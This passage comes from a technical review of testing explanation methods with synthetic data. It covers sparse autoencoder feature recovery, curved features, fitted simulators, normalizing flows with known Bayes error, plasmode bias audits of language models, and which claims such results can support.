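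This failure comes partly from the scoring rule. A signed cosine, which Korznikov and colleagues used, would have rejected all five matches, and one-to-one matching would have stopped one latent from counting twice. The audit also examined only the latent with the highest absolute cosine for each feature. Another of the 128 latents, with a slightly lower absolute cosine, might have pointed in the right direction and represented the feature properly.

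### Curved features and belief states

Some planted features are shapes instead of single directions. Bhalla and colleagues built 48 of them in 128 dimensions, using six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each data point is the sum of one position on each of four shapes, plus very little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and k from 3 to 25.

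The paper counts a shape as captured if a small, fixed group of latents, about as many as the shape has dimensions, can reconstruct every position on it. The SAE captured shapes best near k = 4. At lower k, it split each shape among latents that also represented other shapes. At higher k, many redundant latents were active at each point, a pattern the paper calls dilution.

The best k is surprisingly low, given that the shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average and describing four of them in full takes about 10 latents. The requirement is also stricter than this count suggests, because an SAE's coefficients cannot be negative. Two directions with nonnegative coefficients cover only a wedge of the plane, so a circle around the origin needs three. Bhalla and colleagues count two as enough for a circle, because two directions span its plane, but they also report scores for slightly smaller and larger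 groups of latents.

Even where capture failed, the SAE's output contained information about the shapes that a test scoring single latents would have missed. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other. The resulting groups matched the planted shapes, most clearly at k between about 8 and 16.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) planted features that a network has to infer. Five independent random processes, each with its own hidden state, jointly produce every token in a sequence from a vocabulary of 432. The best prediction of the next token depends on a belief about each hidden state given the tokens so far. For three of the processes, this belief is a set of three probabilities, much like the responsibilities in a mixture, and forms a point in a triangle. The beliefs for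 the other two have a rounded geometry.

Levinson trained a small transformer on these sequences and TopK SAEs on its activations, then sorted the latents into groups whose directions share a low-dimensional subspace. Five groups each matched a different process. A linear regression on a group's output explained between 31% and 89% of the variation in the corresponding belief, averaging 61%. These results are from the best of many settings. A regression on the transformer's full activations would show how much of the unexplained variation the transformer itself had failed to represent.

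### Reconstruction as a stand-in for recovery

Explained variance does not reliably show whether an SAE found the planted features. It can be high for an SAE that missed them, since random directions can score almost as well in a crowded space. It can also be low for the correct dictionary, which reconstructs poorly when L0 is too low. Comparing SAEs at the same L0 does not solve the problem, because the wrong dictionary in *Sparse but Wrong* scored higher than the correct one in such a comparison.

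Other indirect measures can also mislead. Shi and colleagues note that in Chanin's audit, the accuracy of single latents as detectors stayed above 99% while the average matched cosine ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Accuracy is a weak test for rarely active features.

Some failures occur because the SAE's design does not match the planted structure. A ReLU latent cannot isolate a cluster that no flat boundary separates from the rest, and a prototype cannot represent one part of a sum. More data would not help in either case. Curved features are a milder mismatch, because a group of latents can represent a curved feature even when a single latent cannot.

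In Korznikov and colleagues' test with equal frequencies, the data were a sum of fixed directions, the SAEs had the right number of latents and the right L0, and one design recovered nearly everything, so the failures of the other three must come from their designs or training. The cause is less clear in SynthSAEBench, because its SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features, which makes them more likely to blend features even though every feature is a single direction.

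None of these experiments compares the same SAEs on a mixture and a sum built from the same components. A tester could do this by fixing a set of Gaussian components and generating a series of datasets from them. Each point would be a draw from one component in the first dataset, the sum of draws from two components in the second, from four in the third, and so on. The first dataset is an ordinary mixture, so the tester can set its overlap and compute the Bayes error. Running ReLU, TopK and SpaDE on each dataset, along with an oracle that is given the number of draws, would show when prototypes stop working and whether directions then work better.

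## What a result says about real data

Users want to know how an explanation method will behave on their own data, where the correct explanations are unknown. Failures on synthetic data are better evidence of this than successes are.

### Why failure is more informative than success

Suppose a developer claims that a method recovers the relevant features whenever certain conditions hold. If the method fails on one mixture that meets the conditions, the claim is false, however artificial the mixture is. Success on one mixture does not prove the claim, because the method could still fail on another. Haufe and colleagues likewise write that benchmarks with a known answer can invalidate a method through a counterexample but can validate it only partially, because no benchmark covers every configuration found in real data.

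Repeating a successful test on data from one generator reduces uncertainty only about how the method performs on that generator's data. If a method passes on 30 independent datasets from the generator, the tester can be 95% confident that the method's failure rate on such data is below 10%, but the passes set no such limit for data from another source.

A low score is a counterexample only if the tester has ruled out other causes. The model must use the planted mechanism, the answer key must match what the method is meant to report, and an oracle must show that the sample contained enough information. The data must also meet the method's assumptions. A common shortcut for computing SHAP values assumes independent features, so a poor score on correlated features does not refute a claim limited to independent ones, but it does mean that users with correlated features cannot rely on that claim.

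A counterexample disproves the claim that a method always works, but not the claim that it usually works. Estimating how often the method fails in practice also requires knowing how common the counterexample's structure is in real data.

Success on synthetic mixtures supports using a method on real data that resemble the mixtures in the properties that affect the method's score. A factorial experiment can identify some of these properties. If the score stays the same from 10 to 1,000 features but falls sharply as correlation rises, the user should check the correlations in the real data first. The experiment provides no evidence about the effects of properties it held fixed, such as the shape of the components.

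### The objection that simple mixtures are unfair

Haufe and colleagues state that suppressor variables occur widely in real data, so a developer whose method fails on a mixture containing them has only a weak objection that real data lack this difficulty. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and age is a suppressor because normal blood pressure depends on it. Lighting and weather can also be suppressors in photographs. These examples are ordinary, but Haufe and colleagues do not estimate how many real data sets contain suppressors.

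The difficulty can also arise when a feature's association with the class isn't exactly zero. Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation ρ within each of two classes, and their means differ between the classes by δ₁ and δ₂. The optimal weights are proportional to δ₁ − ρδ₂ and δ₂ − ρδ₁. With δ₁ = 1, δ₂ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, they are 0.95 and −0.40. The second feature's mean is slightly higher in the positive class, yet the feature has a sizeable negative weight. When both differences are positive, the second weight is negative whenever ρ exceeds δ₂/δ₁. A user with labelled data can check for this reversal by comparing each feature's class means with its weight in a fitted linear classifier.

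The objection is stronger for overlap, because some simulations use more overlap than real data sets seem to have. *Benchmarking distance-based partitioning methods for mixed-type data* uses average overlaps from 0.001 to 0.02. Citing a 2016 study by Shireman and colleagues, it describes this range as running from less overlap than in typical demonstration data sets for clustering to much more. Motegi and Seki's simulation went up to 0.1. But researchers may choose demonstration data sets because their clusters are easy to see, so other real data could overlap more.

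The amount of overlap affected recovery more than any of the six other factors in the 2022 benchmark. Averaged over eight clustering methods, the adjusted Rand index fell from 0.55 at the lowest overlap to 0.11 at the highest. Overlap in the original mixtures cannot explain such a low score. For equally common clusters, an average overlap of 0.02 limits the Bayes error to 2% with three clusters and 7% with eight. But after setting the overlap, the researchers converted 20% to 80% of the features into four-level categories. This discarded information and made the clusters harder to separate than the stated overlap suggests.

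Researchers sometimes also defend sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by arguing that they do badly on language models because the models' features are not single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench so that every feature is a single direction, and none of the SAEs they tested recovered the features perfectly. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails when its central assumption holds is unlikely to work on a language model.

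That argument also holds only if the benchmark is no harder than a language model in other respects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that they do not know how many features language models have, how strongly those features are correlated or how much their directions overlap. They estimate that the directions in SynthSAEBench are about as crowded as those of a billion features would be in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If such a model has far fewer features, the benchmark could be harder than the real task in this respect.

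### Simulators fitted to real data

Copying some statistics from a real data set can make a test more realistic. Liu and colleagues did this in XAI-Bench for a wine data set (11 chemical measurements and a quality rating) and a forest-fire data set (12 features and the area burned).

1. They scaled the real features to mean 0 and variance 1 and computed their covariance matrix.
2. They drew artificial features from one Gaussian with that covariance matrix.
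3. They labelled each artificial point with a nearest-neighbour model, which bases its prediction on the most similar real points.

To check the result, Liu and colleagues computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and artificial distributions of each feature. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no values. The average was 0.20 for the wine features and 0.17 for the forest-fire features. The divergence for the labels was 0.23 for wine and 0.15 for forest fires. Liu and colleagues call both fits good.

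The divergence equals the information, in bits, that one value gives about whether it is real or artificial, if both are equally likely. At a divergence of 0.20, the best possible classifier would guess correctly between 60% and 76% of the time from a single feature. With a perfect simulator, it would guess correctly 50% of the time. The check looks at each feature separately, so it cannot detect errors in how features vary together. The simulator copies the correlations but not any separate components in the data. The same simplification caused the excess false discoveries in Roquero Gimenez and colleagues' knockoff test.

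Liu and colleagues also trained models on real and simulated wine data and compared their explanations of the same real test points. For SHAP, the mean squared difference was 0.028 to 0.047, versus 1.99 for random scores. Random scores are a weak comparison because they are so large. In a linear model with 11 independent features and a target of variance 1, squared SHAP scores average at most 1/11, or 0.09, so an explanation of all zeros would differ from the real one by no more than that. L2X had the smallest difference, 0.0009 or less, although its scores on the simulator were about as uninformative as random ones. Comparing explanations from two models trained on different halves of the real data would give a better standard.

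The next table shows whether the two simulators ranked five methods similarly. All explanations are of decision trees, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values, wine | Correlation with exact Shapley values, fires | Faithfulness, wine | Faithfulness, fires | ROAR, wine | ROAR, fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.534 | 0.571 | 0.780 | 0.615 |
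| LIME | 0.745 | 0.779 | 0.368 | 0.449 | 0.738 | 0.616 |
| MAPLE | 0.685 | 0.804 | 0.034 | 0.080 | 0.818 | 0.696 |
| breakDown | −0.064 | 0.105 | −0.042 | 0.158 | 0.625 | 0.604 |
| L2X | −0.108 | 0.031 | −0.030 | 0.001 | 0.664 | 0.534 |

On each of these measures, the same method led on both simulators. LIME and MAPLE swapped ranks between the simulators on correlation with the Shapley values, but their difference of 0.025 on the forest-fire data is about as large as LIME's standard deviation of 0.027 over ten trials. Changing the measure affected the rankings more than changing the data did, since MAPLE was best on ROAR and close to random on faithfulness. But both data sets are single Gaussians, so the agreement does not show that the ranking would hold on real wines or fires.

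These simulators also have no planted rule, because the labels come from a nearest-neighbour model. The tester does know the exact distribution of the features, which is enough to compute the trained model's conditional Shapley values. A simulator could match the real data more closely by fitting a mixture of Gaussians instead of a single one, and XAI-Bench already has the formulas for conditioning a mixture.

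### Realistic images with a known Bayes error

Normalizing flows can copy much more than a covariance matrix. Theisen and colleagues start with one Gaussian per class, all with the same covariance, and train an invertible neural network T that maps a Gaussian point z to an image x = T(z).

The Bayes error, the lowest possible error, is the same before and after this transformation. T stretches or compresses the space around each point, which multiplies the density there by some factor. All classes share T, so the factor appears in every term of Bayes' rule and cancels, leaving the responsibilities at x equal to those at z. The tester can therefore compute the error for the Gaussians and apply it to the images.

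The tester can also adjust the overlap after training by multiplying the Gaussian covariance by τ², where τ is called the temperature. With two equally common classes, the Bayes error is Φ(−Δ/(2τ)). At Δ = 4, raising τ from 1 to 2 increases the error from 2.3% to 15.9%. Theisen and colleagues prove that the error never falls as τ rises, for any number of classes. Temperature also changes how varied the images are, so a change in an explanation score may not be due to overlap alone. At low temperatures, the images of each class cluster around its most typical forms.

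A flow's Bayes error is exact for the images it generates, but it may be wrong for the data the flow was trained on. The table compares this Bayes error with the lowest error that Theisen and colleagues found in published work on the real data.

| Data set | Bayes error of the fitted flow | Error already achieved on real data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 2.46% | 0.30% |
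| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST by class (letters and digits) | 16.4% | 24.0% |

On CIFAR-10, a real classifier's error was about one eighth of the flow's Bayes error, so the flow must make the classes overlap far more than they do in the real data. Classifiers had a lower error than the flow's Bayes error on six of the eleven data sets tested, though some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot bound the difference between the flow's Bayes error and the true one.

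For testing feature attribution, there is a more basic problem: the planted explanation changes under the transformation. Suppose z₁ has mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, z₂ is pure noise, and both have variance 1 and are independent within each class. The log odds are 2z₁. Now apply the invertible map

x₁ = z₁ + z₂, x₂ = z₂

The Bayes error is still 15.9%, but the log odds are now 2x₁ − 2x₂. The map has turned a noise feature with zero weight into a suppressor whose weight is equal in magnitude to that of the informative feature. If the map were instead x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂, the log odds would be x₁ + x₂, and both features would be associated with the class.

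In a flow, the log odds of two classes are wᵀT⁻¹(x) + b, and their gradient is Jᵀw, where J is the Jacobian of T⁻¹ at x. Even if w has a nonzero weight on only one Gaussian coordinate, the gradient can be nonzero at every pixel and differ from image to image. The tester can compute this gradient exactly and use it to check whether a method's output matches its definition. But the tester did not choose which pixels matter, so there is no planted set of pixels for the method to recover.

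### Planting effects in real answers

Plasmode data are real observations with an added effect of known size. The tests that put artificial lesions on brain scans or watermarks on photographs use data of this kind. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to audits of bias in language models.

The audits test for interactions, cases where a model's response to two identities together differs from the sum of its responses to each. Many audits flag a combination when it is farther from a reference than either identity alone. In the paper's example, a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. Even without an interaction, the ratings for a Muslim woman are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, so the audit flags the combination.

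To measure such errors, Rahul and colleagues used language models' answers to 82 questionnaire items about 10,000 fictional Indian people, each with six identity attributes. They rebuilt each person's answers by adding together the overall average, the average shift for each of the six attributes, and that person's remainder with a random sign. This kept the effect of each attribute and the size of the noise but removed all interactions. They then planted interactions by shifting the answers for chosen pairs of attributes.

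When no interactions were planted, the usual criterion flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs, and at least one in every data set. Its significance test shuffled identities among people, which removes the separate effects as well as the interactions. With a reference distribution that kept the separate effects, the criterion gave false alarms in 2.7% of data sets but found 32% of the planted interactions. Rahul and colleagues' method, which measures the distance from the sum of the separate effects, found 84%, with false alarms in 8.7% of data sets.

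Which method found more depended on the direction of the planted interaction. When an interaction of 0.4 standard deviations pointed the same way as the separate effects, the corrected criterion found 43% and the new method 38%. When it was at a right angle to them, the corrected criterion found none and the new method 53%. The 32% and 84% come from a pattern copied from real answers, so they are more relevant to practice than results for an arbitrary direction.

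Making the data more realistic can also change which interactions it contains. The models had answered in whole numbers, so one version of the test rounded the artificial answers. Suppose the average answer is 3.0 and each of two attributes adds 0.3. The rounded answers are 3 with neither attribute, 3 with either one and 4 with both, so rounding has created an interaction that was not planted. This effect was noticeable in about 3 of the 738 pairs. Among rounded data sets with no planted interactions, the new method flagged at least one pair in 20%, and four other published methods did so in 73% to 100%.

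Rahul and colleagues also checked the results by changing only two labels in a description. Their method had found an interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation in the original answers, and the relabelling test confirmed it in all 13 openly available models. The relabelling test also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the models. The original analysis had excluded the relevant pairs because too few of the fictional people had both attributes. An audit may therefore find no interaction because it has too little data.

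The three approaches keep different parts of the real data.

| Approach | What it keeps | What it loses | What the tester knows exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Gaussian | Variances and correlations | Separate components and other non-Gaussian structure | The distribution of the features |
| Normalizing flow | Much of each class's appearance, if the fit is good | Control over which pixels matter | The responsibilities and Bayes error |
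| Plasmode answers | The mix of identities, separate effects and size of the noise | The original interactions and any skew in the noise | The planted interactions, before rounding |

### When a Gaussian mixture behaves like real data

For some learning methods, a Gaussian mixture can replace much more complicated data. In *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data …* (2020), Seddik, Louart and colleagues studied images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn Gaussian noise into realistic pictures. They passed the images through standard image-recognition networks and analysed the activations.

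The result concerns the Gram matrix, which contains the inner product of every pair of points. Spectral clustering uses this matrix's main eigenvectors, and support vector machines also depend on the data through it. As the number of points and the number of dimensions grow in a fixed ratio, the matrix has the same main spectral behaviour as the Gram matrix of a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances.

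The proof relies on limits to how fast the networks' outputs can change. Any slowly changing function of high-dimensional Gaussian noise is almost always close to its average. When the GAN and the recognition network are built from layers with limited slopes, the same is true of slowly changing functions of the activations. The slopes must stay bounded as the networks grow, which some training methods enforce. The proof does not cover real photographs, but Seddik and colleagues report that simulations showed the same behaviour for photographs from ImageNet.

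The result supports using mixtures to study methods that depend on the Gram matrix in this way, but not methods that use finer structure. Suppose three independent features are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the class is A when their product is 1 and B when it is −1. Both classes have mean zero and uncorrelated features with variance 1, so their matching Gaussians are identical and no classifier could separate them, although multiplying the three features classifies the original data without error.

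Replacing real activations with matching Gaussians removes the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depend on. If planted directions are at right angles, fill the whole space and have sparse, independent coefficients with equal variance, their sum has the same variance in every direction. A Gaussian with the same covariance has no special directions to recover. A tester who replaced each class with one matching Gaussian could therefore get similar results from spectral clustering but learn nothing about whether an SAE finds features.

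### Evidence on whether rankings carry over

SynthSAEBench offers some evidence that results on synthetic data match those on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that appear in both:

- Matryoshka SAEs score well on measures of feature quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on feature quality.
- Logistic regressions trained with labels detect features better than SAE latents do.
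- Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally well.

The first two patterns persisted in most variations of the benchmark, but when features varied more in strength, standard SAEs matched the planted directions best, ahead of Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models. But researchers already knew the five patterns that the benchmark reproduced, so it did not predict them. Two unrelated rankings of the five designs would also agree on the best one a fifth of the time. The language-model scores are uncertain too, since Chanin's audit found at least one widely used score to be unreliable.

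The match shows that linear features with correlations and a hierarchy are enough to produce these patterns, but language models may produce them for a different reason. A stronger test would rank new designs on the benchmark and publish the ranking before anyone tries the designs on a language model.

Clustering research has compared methods on both simulated and real data. *Benchmarking distance-based partitioning methods for mixed-type data* says that the 2016 paper introducing KAMILA, a method for data with both numbers and categories, reported that its simulation results generalised to real applications. The benchmark's researchers, who had no part in developing any of the methods, also found that KAMILA had the highest average score in their simulations. They describe a 2021 study by Preud'homme and colleagues that used simulated and real data, in which methods that fit a statistical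 model beat most distance-based ones. They consider this unsurprising because the simulated data matched the assumptions of the model-based methods.

Feature attribution is harder to test this way because real data provide no correct ranking to compare with. A tester could rank several methods on a synthetic mixture and again on plasmode data built from a real data set, using the same definition of a correct explanation. Three methods would appear in the same order by chance one time in six, and five methods one time in 120. The tester would need to repeat the comparison on several real data sets, because one match might reflect a similarity between that data set and the mixture.

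### Claims that a result can support

| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| The method fails on a mixture that meets its assumptions, and the model and oracle pass their checks | The method is not reliable under those assumptions alone | The method usually fails on real data |
| The method fails only when the data violate an assumption | Users need to check that assumption | The method fails where the assumption holds |
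| The method succeeds at every tested level of overlap, dimension and correlation | The method works on this family of mixtures at those settings | The method works on data with other structure |
| The method succeeds on a hand-built model | The method can explain that mechanism | The method can explain trained networks |
| Method A beats method B on one planted mechanism | A is better at recovering that mechanism by that score | A is better for every purpose |
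| A benchmark reproduces a pattern seen in language models | The benchmark's assumptions are enough to produce the pattern | The pattern has the same cause in language models |
| The method finds nothing in real data but usually finds effects planted in them | Effects like the planted ones are unlikely to be present | No effects are present |
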